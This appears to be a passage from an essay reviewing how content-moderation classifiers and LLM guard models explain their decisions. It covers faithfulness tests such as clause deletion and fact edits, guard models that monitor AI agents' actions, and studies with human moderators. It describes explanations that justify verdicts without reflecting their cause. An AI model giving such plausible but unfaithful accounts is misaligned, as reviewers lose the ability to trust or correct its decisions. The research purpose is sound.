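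The illustration could be turned into a practical test by swapping the explanations of two listings flagged under the same clause and asking a reader whether anything is wrong. The reader would find nothing wrong with B after any swap, but would reject D because the capsules are missing from the other listing. Chen and colleagues' test with irrelevant sentences similarly replaces an item's explanation with a general statement about the same label. But their replacements do not come from other items with that label, so the test does not show whether an explanation would fit those items equally well.

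### Predicting other cases

Some researchers want nearly the opposite of specificity. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) argue that an explanation should help people predict what the model will do with inputs they have not seen. If it helped them predict only the case it explains, they would need a new explanation for every input. Testing on that case also brings back the problem of leakage, because the explanation may contain the label.

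They call their alternative counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes new questions that the explanation might help to answer.
2. People decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. They discard a question if the explanation implies nothing about it.
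3. The researchers put the remaining questions to the original model and compare its answers with the ones people expected.

Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the expected and actual answers match. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is high when an explanation applies to varied cases.

On StrategyQA, the precision of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was between 77% and 84%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. A true explanation could still mislead. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (0.01 to 0.02) or with its generality. Both models are now old, but Mayne and colleagues' results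 for newer ones were also mixed.

This measure treats explanation B quite differently. Suppose the classifier flags every listing that names a prescription drug, and a reader who knows of no other relevant rule uses B to predict four cases:

| New listing | Reader expects | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin tablets, £8 | Flag | Flag |
| Box of tea, £10 | Allow | Allow |
| Poster of the penicillin molecule, £6 | Allow | Flag |
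| Empty amoxicillin tin, £10 | Allow | Flag |

B has high generality because it covers very different items, but its precision is only 50%. Its two failed predictions are useful to a developer because they show that the classifier does not follow the clause. D might support predictions only about similar sales, such as 30 capsules for £12. Those would all be right, so D would have perfect precision but low generality, and the fault would stay hidden. A serial number supports no predictions, so this test would exclude it.

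Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extend the method to tasks in which a model writes free text. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers split each explanation into separate points. For a new input to which all the points apply, precision is the share of them that appear in the model's output. Annotators used this method to compare GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of news summaries with its explanations of medical suggestions:

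| Task | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.51 to 0.59 |

The news explanations did better on both measures, but they were rule restatements by design. The prompt included an instruction not to reveal the topic or any details of the article, and a warning of a heavy penalty for being "too specific". The example in the prompt is about a woman who gave a kidney to a stranger, but its explanation begins, "Start by highlighting the subject's key decision or action", which would suit almost any news story. This explanation's precision is also easy to achieve, because a competent summary will usually mention the key event whether or not the model follows its own explanation.

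The medical explanations had to name the patient's symptoms, such as sneezing that had lasted more than three months. They applied to fewer cases, and the model's advice often did not match them. Part of the gap may come from the method. GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and annotators judged its splits correct for only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of the news ones.

### When the two aims conflict

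A reviewer judging one flag needs a local explanation, while a developer checking the classifier for faults needs a global one, and a single short sentence has to favour one or the other.

A slightly longer explanation can give both the fact and the general reason it matters: "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin. Amoxicillin is available only on prescription, and we flag any offer of such a medicine for money." The reviewer can check the listing for the capsules. Anyone else can use the rule at the end to predict that penicillin tablets will be flagged and an empty tin will not. If the tin is flagged, they will have found a fault. This explanation has the structure of Hempel's covering-law model.

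A short explanation works less well where small details change the decision. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise. A model might suggest warming up and training less hard. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might advise them to stop taking it. A general statement that predicted both answers would need an exception for caffeine and for every other detail that could matter. For such decisions, a short explanation can give the facts that mattered in this case, but it will predict the next decision poorly.

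## Whether the cited clause and fact decided the case

Explanation D names facts about Listing 1 and implies a clause of the policy. Someone can test whether the clause or one of the facts decided the label by changing it and running the classifier again. If the classifier still flags the listing, the label did not depend on that clause or fact alone.

An ordinary classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, so removing one clause requires retraining the classifier. Guard models are easier to test. They are language models that judge text against a written policy and return a verdict, often with an explanation, and the newer ones read the policy each time they judge a text.

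### How guard models use a policy

Early guard models learned a fixed list of harms in training. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, describe two later ones that accept any policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard interprets a policy that a developer supplies, and DynaGuard returns a quick classification with written reasoning to justify it. (Kazemi Rad also worked on DynaGuard.) A marketplace could use either in much the same way:

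1. A program puts the clauses of the policy and the text of the listing into one prompt.
2. The guard model writes a verdict, with or without its reasoning.
3. The program reads the verdict and removes or allows the listing.

If the marketplace changes a clause, the new wording should apply to the next listing without any retraining.

A language model generates each word from the words before it, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the verdict, but the model might have given the same verdict without it.

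### Facts, rule and application in separate fields

Two unrelated guard models from autumn 2026 have the name AdaGuard. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built theirs at the bank Capital One. It checks a user's message against a list of policies and divides its reasoning into fields. For Listing 1 and the medicines clause, they might read as follows:

| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the input | The seller offers 20 unopened capsules of amoxicillin for £10. |
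| Understanding of the policy | The clause covers any offer to sell a medicine that needs a prescription. |
| Application of the policy to the input | Amoxicillin needs a prescription and the capsules are for sale, so the listing meets both conditions. |
| Answer | Violation |

The first three fields correspond to Toulmin's data, his warrant and the application step. Explanation B would fill only the policy field. Separating the fields also helps a reviewer locate a mistake. If the model flags the empty tin, it has either described the tin as a medicine in the first field or treated the name of a medicine as an offer of one in the third.

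The model writes the first field once and the others separately for each policy. In its automatic mode, it rates each policy as easy or hard to apply to the message and omits the policy and application fields for the easy ones. After training, it wrote those two fields for about 32% of policies in the test set. A reviewer would therefore get no application step for most plain cases. This is reasonable if the model recognises plain cases correctly, though the flag on the empty tin might look like a plain case.

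The training examples came from another language model, Gemma-4-31B, which wrote the reasoning and the verdicts. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each example from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and a score of 4 was a pass:

- **Logic:** the steps follow from one another and lead to the verdict.
- **Correctness:** the verdict is right.
- **Informativeness:** the reasoning applies the policy's main criteria to the specific content of the input, without restating what is already known.
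- **Structure:** every policy has its own reasoning, under the right number.
- **Boundaries:** the reasoning for a policy uses only that policy and the input, and brings in no outside standards.

The informativeness criterion is close to the definition of an instance-specific explanation. A quoted clause would fail this criterion because quoting a clause doesn't apply it to the input. The boundaries criterion prohibits the model from substituting its own idea of harm for the policy, but a judge can only check whether the text mentions such an idea. The model could have relied on one without writing it down.

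Kazemi Rad and colleagues had one person score 82 of these examples independently. The person and GPT-OSS-120B gave the same pass-or-fail judgment 93% of the time for correctness, but 85% of the time for informativeness and for boundaries. Informativeness had the lowest agreement of the five criteria, at 0.82, on a statistic that corrects for chance. Judging whether reasoning has properly used the facts is probably harder than judging whether the verdict is right. The check covers Gemma's training examples, not AdaGuard's own explanations, and it does not test whether the reasoning produced the verdict.

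### What written reasoning costs

The researchers compared guard models on five public safety benchmarks and on a set of policies that AdaGuard had not seen in training. They used F1, a score that combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of violations it finds. The averages over all the tasks were:

| Guard model | Reasoning | Output tokens | Seconds per example | F1 |
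|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | Off | 58 | 2.3 | 83.3% |
| DynaGuard-8B | On | 151 | 6.7 | 83.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Low effort | 199 | 8.1 | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | High effort | 1,600 | 63.0 | 82.0% |
| Capital One's AdaGuard | Off | 116 | 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Capital One's AdaGuard | Automatic | 669 | 7.5 | 90.3% |
| Capital One's AdaGuard | On | 1,069 | 11.6 | 89.7% |

Full reasoning made AdaGuard's output nine times as long and raised its F1 by 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. gpt-oss-safeguard got its worst score by far at the highest reasoning effort. On these benchmarks, the main reason to produce a long explanation is therefore to give people something to read.

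Reasoning helped more on hard cases than the averages suggest. The researchers had three models judge each pair of a message and a policy 32 times, and called a pair hard if any of the three gave its less common verdict at least five times. Before the final stage of training, reasoning raised the main AdaGuard model's F1 by 7 to 9 points on hard pairs and made little difference on easy ones. Hart's borderline vehicles in the park would probably be hard pairs, where a written application step also helps the model reach the right verdict.

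### Whether the reasoning changed the verdict

The final stage of training included a direct test of the written reasoning. Whenever the model chose to reason about a policy, the researchers also had it judge the same message and policy without reasoning. They then rewarded the model according to the difference:

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 |
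| Right | Right | 1.0 for a hard pair, 0.8 for an easy one |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

GPT-OSS-120B also scored the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5, and this score adjusted the reward. A verdict worth 1.5 points earned 2.25 with excellent reasoning and 0.75 with very poor reasoning. Good reasoning did not reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict, because the model could then have learned to defend its mistakes well.

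By the end of training, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict for about 23% of the policies the model reasoned about and changed a right one to wrong for about 17%. For a version built on another base model, Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were 20% and 18%. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the verdicts with and without reasoning differed in roughly 40% of cases and matched in the other 60%.

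Part of the 40% must be chance, because these were separate runs and the model's answers vary between runs. The 60% means that a reviewer cannot assume a verdict depended on the reasoning written above it. It does not show that the reasoning was false, since a model may reach the same conclusion for the same reasons without writing them down. The comparison tests the reasoning as a whole, so it does not show which clause or fact mattered.

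### One analysis for all the clauses

*ADAGUARD* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the other model of that name, which judges records of what an AI agent did, such as the messages it sent and the files it changed, against a policy of 1 to 100 rules. The model writes one overall analysis, then lists the identifiers of all the violated rules or gives a marker that there are none.

A single analysis covering every rule is shorter than a separate one for each, but it can leave unclear which fact falls under which rule. Suppose a listing for capsules breaks both the medicines clause and a clause against links to banned pharmacies. If the analysis mentions the capsules and the link and then gives the two clause numbers, the reader has to match them, which is easy with two clauses but much harder with nine.

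Feng and colleagues state that neither the analyses in their training data nor the ones their model writes are verified accounts of its internal computation. Their reward also depends on the list of violated rules and the format of the answer, not on whether the facts in the analysis are correct. If the model lists the right rule for Listing 1 but describes the capsules as tablets, it still earns the full reward.

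### Deleting the violated clause

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether guard models depend on the clause that a text violates. They used DynaBench, a set of examples that accompanies DynaGuard, in which the average policy has 13.8 clauses and the longest has 91. For each violating example, they deleted only the clauses it violated. The text then broke none of the remaining rules, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

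The verdict changed to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The verdict changed in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply written policies.

With the whole policy deleted, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B therefore needs some policy in the prompt before it will flag a text, but it often does not need the clause that the text violates. The presence of any rules may trigger it to flag harm based on what it learned in training.

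The rates for the three models are not strictly comparable. They may cover only the texts that each model flagged at first, in which case the models were tested on different texts. Or they may cover all the violating texts, in which case a model that flags very little gets a high score without using the clause. Qwen3-4B could benefit from this, because its F1 with the full policy is only 27% on a version of the benchmark, against 57% for DynaGuard-8B, which suggests that it misses many violations. Either way, the 36% for DynaGuard-8B is hard to dismiss, because it means that the model still flagged most of the texts after the rule against them was removed.

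Suppose DynaGuard-8B flags 100 listings, quotes the violated clause under each, and behaves as it did in the test. It would have flagged about 64 of them even without the quoted clause. For those 64, the quotation may still be a correct justification, because the listing does break the clause, but "we flagged this because of clause 7" would be misleading. Li and colleagues measured verdicts, not explanations, so their results do not show what DynaGuard would write if clause 7 were removed.

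A clause can also contribute to a decision that would have been the same without it. The listing that named a medicine, asked for payment and linked to a banned pharmacy violated two clauses, each sufficient for a flag, so it would still have been flagged if either one were removed. Such cases should be rare in this experiment, because the researchers removed every clause that the benchmark labelled as violated by the text. But some labels may be wrong, and a strict reader might find that a neighbouring clause covers the same text.

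The result matters most to the policy's writers. If the marketplace decides to allow sales of kitchen knives and deletes the clause against them, a guard model with a low rate may keep removing listings for them, and the marketplace would learn this only from complaints.

A high rate, however, does not show that the model applied the clause correctly. A model might flag the empty tin but stop flagging it once the medicines clause is removed. It would pass the test because the clause decided the case, even though it wrongly classified the tin as a medicine.

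### Changing the order of the clauses

Li and colleagues also rearranged the clauses, which should make no difference to a verdict. On another benchmark, GuardSet-X, they checked how often a model's verdict on a text stayed the same across different orders:

| Model | Same verdict | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 89% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
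| GuardReasoner-3B | 66% | 60.7% | 67.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 87% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy, so its success depended partly on the clauses' positions in the list. GuardReasoner-3B, which always reasons before it answers, changed its verdicts most often, although its accuracy rose, so written reasoning does not guarantee a stable verdict. The standard deviations in the first column add nothing to the averages, because the average of a yes-or-no measure determines its standard deviation (an average of 79.64%, for example, always gives 40.27 points). The paper nevertheless cites their large size as evidence that many verdicts flip arbitrarily.

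Li and colleagues propose a remedy that shortens the explanation. Their model, LPG, learned from examples with shuffled policies and varied selections of clauses. It reasons in ten internal steps that produce no words, then writes only a verdict and a clause number, such as "unsafe, policy 3". On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted clauses, it was right 72.2% of the time, against 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B and 73.1% for a version that wrote out its reasoning in full. The version that wrote out its reasoning took almost five times as long.

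LPG thus loses less than one point of accuracy by not writing out its reasoning, but a clause number is the shortest way to restate a rule.

### Two scores for the reasoning and the verdict

A guard model can also produce reasoning that identifies a violation but a verdict that allows the input. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two scores. Policy grounding is high if the explanation identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the right rule and connects it to the input. Decision entailment is high if the verdict follows from the explanation.

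The following examples for Listing 1 show how the scores should come apart:

| Explanation | Verdict | Policy grounding | Decision entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine, for £10." | Prohibited | High | High |
| "It costs only £10, and we prohibit cheap listings." | Prohibited | Low | High |
| "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine, for £10." | Allowed | High | Low |
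| "Listings may not offer prescription medicines for sale." | Prohibited | Low | Middling |

The explanation about cheap listings fails on grounding because the policy has no such rule, although the verdict would follow if it did. D fails on entailment when the verdict is "allowed". Wang and colleagues call this "under-enforcement", and they call the opposite case "over-enforcement", where the model blocks the text despite reasoning that nothing is wrong with it.

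Explanation B, in the last row, does badly on both scores. It does not explain why this listing falls under the rule, which the paper counts as weak grounding. The entailment scoring instructions also give only 4 to 6 points out of 10 when a model calls a text harmful without evidence. These criteria therefore penalise an explanation that only quotes the rule, while REV might reward it.

Language models assign both scores, so the quality of the result depends on the judge. For the empty tin, the explanation "It offers amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine" fully supports the verdict "prohibited", and the grounding score will drop only if the judge detects the word "empty". The two scores also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Entailment is supposed to depend only on the explanation and the verdict, but the judge also receives the original text and deducts points if the explanation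 misreads its context.

Wang and colleagues combine the scores into a weighted average, which cannot distinguish a model that contradicts itself from one that is merely vague. With equal weights, an explanation that scores 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment gets a 6, and so does one that scores 6 for both.

### A small gain in accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained ConsisGuard in two stages to improve these scores. In the first stage, they gave a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, texts with the correct verdicts, had it write an explanation for each, and trained ConsisGuard on the explanations with high combined scores. Because DeepSeek-R1 was given the verdicts, its explanations were justifications for them, not records of how any model had reached a verdict. Li and colleagues produced the explanations for LPG's training in the same way.

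In the second stage, the researchers traced which of the model's components affected the written reasoning and which affected the verdict. The two groups only partly overlapped, which is one reason the reasoning might not match the verdict. The researchers then trained the model to keep the two groups' activity in the same relationship as in its most consistent examples. They caution that these components do not fully explain the model's behavior.

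The results below are for the version with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The base model is the one training started from.

| | Judging users' prompts | Judging models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, base model | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Consistency after the first stage only | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Consistency, ConsisGuard | 9.39 | 9.41 |
| F1 after the first stage only | 81.10% | 80.78% |
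| F1, ConsisGuard | 81.58% | 81.65% |
| F1, GuardReasoner-8B | 80.82% | 81.22% |

ConsisGuard scores 0.76 points higher than GuardReasoner-8B on prompts and 0.43 higher on responses. Wang and colleagues also report that both under-enforcement and over-enforcement became less common. The second stage raises consistency by about 0.3 points out of 10, which is hard to interpret because the base model's score on prompts differs by more than that between two of the paper's tables (8.02 and 8.39).

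A higher consistency score did not always mean better verdicts. When the researchers trained the same model with DPO, a common method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, it scored 9.65 for consistency on prompts, above ConsisGuard's 9.36, but its F1 was lower, at 80.69%. A smaller model trained with only the second stage had a consistency score of 8.53 and an F1 of 74.09%, while training with only the first gave 8.20 and 80.59%. Evidently a model can learn to write explanations that match its verdicts without getting the verdicts right.

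A judge who reads only the finished text also cannot tell what caused the verdict. If a guard model flags every listing that contains the word "amoxicillin" and then writes D under Listing 1, both scores are high even though the word alone caused the verdict.

### Editing the facts

To detect a case like that, someone has to change the listing. D relies on the capsules, the drug and the price, and three edits show how this model responds to each:

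| Change to Listing 1 | New listing | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An empty tin replaces the capsules | "Amoxicillin 500 mg, empty tin, £10" | Flag |
| Vitamin C replaces the amoxicillin | "Vitamin C 500 mg, 20 capsules, unopened, £10" | Allow |
| The price disappears | "Amoxicillin 500 mg, 20 capsules, unopened" | Flag |

Only the change of drug alters the label, so D is a sound justification but not a faithful explanation. The vitamin C edit on its own could not have shown this, because it removes both the word "amoxicillin" and the medicine. The empty-tin edit removes the medicine but keeps the word, so it shows which of the two the label depends on.

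The tester can also insert a word that changes the label and check whether the new explanation mentions it. Suppose the classifier allows "Chemist's tin, 1970s, for display, £10" but flags it once the word "amoxicillin" comes before "tin". If its explanation is that old tins may contain harmful residues, it has omitted the word that changed the label. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2023, using a program that searched for insertions that changed a model's prediction.

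An explanation can pass the insertion test without being faithful, because one that copies out the whole listing will always mention the inserted word. An explanation can also fail unfairly, for example if it says "a penicillin antibiotic" and the program searches only for "amoxicillin".

Deleting facts one at a time has a different weakness. The listing with two sufficient reasons stays flagged after any single deletion, so a tester might conclude that none of the facts mattered. To avoid this, the tester has to change facts in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text.

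A guard model's verdict on the same listing can also vary randomly between runs, so a single change of verdict is weak evidence that an edit mattered. If the model flags the original in 30 of 32 runs and the edited version in 12 of 32, the edit has clearly made a difference. The instructions should stay the same throughout, because Feldhus and Kopf warn that a language model's explanations are highly sensitive to the exact prompt.

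Feng and colleagues used edits of this kind for training. In some examples, they kept the policy fixed and changed one recorded fact, such as whether the agent had permission or whether it carried out or refused a request. In others, they kept the record fixed and changed the policy. The correct verdict can depend on a fine distinction, such as whether a rule forbids attempting an operation or completing it. If the agent's tool call fails, it has broken the first kind of rule but not the second.

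Their four-billion-parameter model was right on 89.3% of their own test examples, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, their model scored 71.8% and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. Each model did better on the benchmark its own developers had built, so it is unclear how well training on edited pairs transfers to other policies. These figures also measure only the verdicts. The same pairs could test explanations, by checking whether the analysis mentions the fact that changed.

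### When a sound justification is enough

A reviewer who only wants to confirm a single flag doesn't need any of this testing, because D gives her a true and relevant reason that she can check.

Reversing a flag is different, because a listing can still break the rules when the stated reason for flagging it is wrong. Suppose a listing for an empty amoxicillin tin links to a banned pharmacy in its last line. The classifier flagged it because of the link but gave the reason as "It offers amoxicillin". The reviewer sees that the tin is empty, allows the listing and misses the link. A faithful explanation would have directed her to it. Even then, a listing may have a second reason that justifies the flag on its own, so she needs either to see all the reasons or to check the listing against the other clauses.

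A reviewer depends even more on a faithful explanation when she cannot examine the whole item. If a classifier flags a two-hour video and cites a scene at minute 40, she will probably watch little else. If that scene is harmless and the classifier reacted to something at minute 95, she will clear the video without seeing what triggered the flag.

Decisions about groups of flags also need faithful explanations. Suppose the marketplace discovers that its classifier flags empty tins and wants to reverse every similar mistake. The quickest way is to search for flags with the same explanation, but this works only if those flags also have the same cause. Some explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested were misleading about similar cases, so relying on such a search would probably reverse some correct flags and miss some mistakes. A policy writer who wants to know what will happen if a clause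 changes also needs faithful explanations, and the clause-deletion test checks for this directly.

The reviewer's reply is hardest to defend when every flag is correct. Suppose two sellers each post 20 capsules of amoxicillin for £10, and the classifier flags only the listing from the seller with a foreign name. D is true of the flagged listing, and the listing does break the rule, so a reviewer who checks D will rightly confirm the flag. But the name decided which seller lost a listing. The reviewer could discover this by changing only the seller's name and running the classifier again, but not by checking D.

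## Experiments with content moderators

Only experiments can show whether explanations like D help reviewers at work. "Help" can mean four things:

- Speed: the reviewer decides sooner.
- Accuracy: more of the reviewer's decisions are right.
- Catching errors: the reviewer reverses more of the classifier's wrong decisions.
- Stated preference: the reviewer says that she likes or wants the explanation.

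An explanation can provide one of these without the others. Suppose the marketplace's classifier flags 1,000 listings, and 900 of the flags are right. A reviewer who confirms every flag without reading it is very fast and 90% accurate, but she catches none of the 100 errors. A second reviewer reverses 80 of the wrong flags and mistakenly reverses 80 of the right ones. He is also 90% accurate, but he catches most of the errors.

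### A quoted rule against tagged words

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, compared a rule restatement with an instance-specific explanation directly. Their participants were 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, a social media platform, who judged whether posts broke the platform's policy in three settings:

1. The post alone.
2. The post with the rule it was supposed to have broken.
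3. The post with tags on the words that were supposed to have broken the rule.

One of the paper's examples is the post "immigrants are parasites". The rule for it describes content that targets people for a protected characteristic, such as their ethnicity, with dehumanising comparisons to insects, and would fit any post of that kind. The tags mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Each tag links words in the post to the condition they meet, so it is a very short application of the rule to the facts.

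Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each setting, and never saw the same post twice. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the posts so that every block of 800 appeared in all three settings. They also simulated a classifier that makes mistakes. In each setting, 80% of the posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation, 10% broke it but had a wrong explanation, and 10% did not break it. The researchers told the moderators to judge the post, not the explanation.

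The rule changed the time per post by an estimated 0.02 seconds, which is far too little to distinguish from zero. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of about 18 seconds. That adds up to 18 minutes over 800 posts, which take about four hours.

| Number of moderators (out of 25) | Rule | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly faster than with the post alone | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
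| Significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Used them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored them | 3 | 2 |

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, 8% preferred the rule and 8% had no preference. The table shows that 80% looked at the rule only when in doubt, which is to be expected of people who already know the policy.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Without explanations, individual moderators agreed with the reference labels on 73% to 92% of posts. Crowd workers had created those labels for an existing dataset, and the researchers adjusted some of them to fit Snapchat's policy. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels, since platforms normally treat moderators' decisions as the standard.

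The posts that did not break the policy are the best test of whether moderators catch errors. In one, somebody quotes the statement that women are "scum" and replies "Shut up". One of the correct tags marks the reply as a rejection of the insult. The researchers removed that tag and left the others, so the explanation described a dehumanising comparison and omitted the words that made the post acceptable. On such posts, too, the moderators were about as accurate with the tags as without them, so the tags neither noticeably misled them nor helped them catch errors.

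### How far the result can be trusted

Calabrese and colleagues had people rather than a model write the correct tags, because the best published model scored only 53% F1 and wrong explanations would have made it impossible to measure how much correct ones help. The 7.4% saving therefore applies to a system that explains most posts correctly, and even then some moderators complained about inaccurate tags.

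The order of the settings also mattered. Of the nine moderators who began with the tags, two were faster with them and three were slower, though one of those three said they had ignored the tags. Of the 16 who saw the tags later, seven were faster with them and none was slower. Nearly half of the 25 said that the posts differed from the ones they usually review, so the moderators probably needed time to get used to them.

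This makes the individual results hard to interpret, but it affects the average less. Each setting came first for eight or nine moderators, so the effect of practice should mostly cancel out. The tags came first slightly more often than the other settings, which would put them at a disadvantage, if anything.

The standard error of 0.32 seconds probably understates the uncertainty about how much time the tags would save another team. The statistical analysis allows for some moderators being faster than others in general, but it assumes that the tags save everyone the same amount of time, and the individual results suggest that they don't.

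The main limitation in comparing rules with cases is that the two explanations also differed in format. The rule was a paragraph of prose, which takes time to read, while the tags were short and placed on the words of the post itself, which showed moderators where to look. The tags could have saved time because they were specific to the post, because they were brief, or because they directed moderators' attention.

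Two more settings would help separate these causes. One would give the specific content as a sentence, such as "'Are parasites' compares immigrants to insects". The other would give the general content in a short visual form, such as a badge beside the post that reads "dehumanising speech". If moderators worked faster with the sentence but not with the badge, specificity would be the likely cause.

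The moderators' comments also suggest that tags have limits. Several said they still had to read the whole post to understand the highlighted expressions in context. In their regular work, moderators are usually unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, or missing cultural context, and tagging an unfamiliar word does not explain it. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free text for complex posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed.

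### Stating what a post implies

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested free-text explanations that briefly state the stereotype a post implies. In one post, somebody asks for one of the boys to carry something out because it is "too heavy for you". The post contains no insult or slur to highlight. The explanation was that the post targets women and implies they are physically weak. This applies the rule to the post by stating a relevant fact that the words only imply.

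The participants were 454 crowd workers who played the role of moderators. They all judged the same 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were toxic in a subtle way and ten looked toxic but were not. For each post they chose one of four labels, from "allow" to "block". The researchers divided them at random into four groups. One group had no explanation, and another had only the name of the targeted group. A third had explanations by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and the last had explanations that two of the researchers wrote. The groups chose the right label this often:

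| Explanation | Easy | Subtly toxic | Only looks toxic | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 81.5% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Written by people | 84.4% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 66.5% |

The human-written explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points on both kinds of hard post and made no real difference on easy ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts but lowered it by about as much on the posts that only looked toxic, so they had no overall effect.

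The explanations also slowed participants down. The median time per post was 10.6 seconds without an explanation and about 15 seconds with any of the three kinds. One kind gave only the name of the targeted group, which is a word or two long, so reading cannot account for the delay in that condition. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to extra thought. More participants in that condition found the task mentally demanding (56%, against 41% with either kind of full explanation). They knew whom the post was supposed to target, but had to work out for themselves what it implied.

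Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for the subtly toxic posts were correct. One post was a joke that in Alabama a dating site and a site for tracing ancestors are the same website. GPT-3.5 explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites and named no target. Without an explanation, 55% of participants flagged the post, compared with 40% of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanation and 60% of those who saw the human one, which pointed out the implication that people in Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5's explanation mentioned facts of the post but did not connect them to the rule. Wrong explanations can evidently lead people to rely on them too much, as well as fail to help.

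The human explanations may have helped partly because they revealed the correct verdict. Every explanation of a toxic post named a group, every explanation of an acceptable post gave the group as "N/A", and the human writers were always right. A note that gave only the correct verdict might also have raised accuracy, but no participants received one.

The other conditions offer a partial check. According to an earlier version of the paper, *BiasX* (2023), a model also named the targeted group in the condition that showed only that group. Participants in that condition and those given GPT-3.5's full explanations could therefore infer a model's verdict in the same way, but only the full explanations added a sentence about what the post implied. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in the two conditions, at 61.7% and 61.8%. This suggests that the sentence added little when a model wrote it,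 but the comparison does not show whether a sentence that is always correct would help.

Participants did not always accept the verdict that the explanation supported. When the four labels are reduced to "toxic" and "not toxic", participants given human explanations were right on only 64% of the subtly toxic posts, although every explanation supported the correct answer. Many of them may have understood the explanation but disagreed that the post was offensive. Across the whole experiment, accuracy was 67% among strongly liberal participants and 55% among strongly conservative ones, a wider gap than any explanation produced. Professional moderators might respond differently, because they apply a policy whether or not they agree with it. The experiment also used only thirty posts, and a different selection could have given quite different averages.

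### What highlighted words leave out

An explanation can be specific to the post and still not help people detect a classifier's mistakes. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested explanations that highlight the words a classifier relied on. One network in the classifier selected words from a comment, and another predicted the comment's toxicity from those words alone. The highlights marked those words, so they were more faithful than most explanations.

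The researchers asked 108 crowd workers for their opinions of 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Another 480 then estimated what share of those workers had called each comment toxic, by choosing one of four ranges, such as 50% to 75%. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it chose the right range for only 37.5% of the 96. People could have improved just by agreeing more often with a more accurate classifier, but they could benefit from this one only by telling its good predictions from its bad ones.

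In the results below for the four main conditions, a miss is an estimate in too low a range, and a false alarm is one in too high a range.

| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

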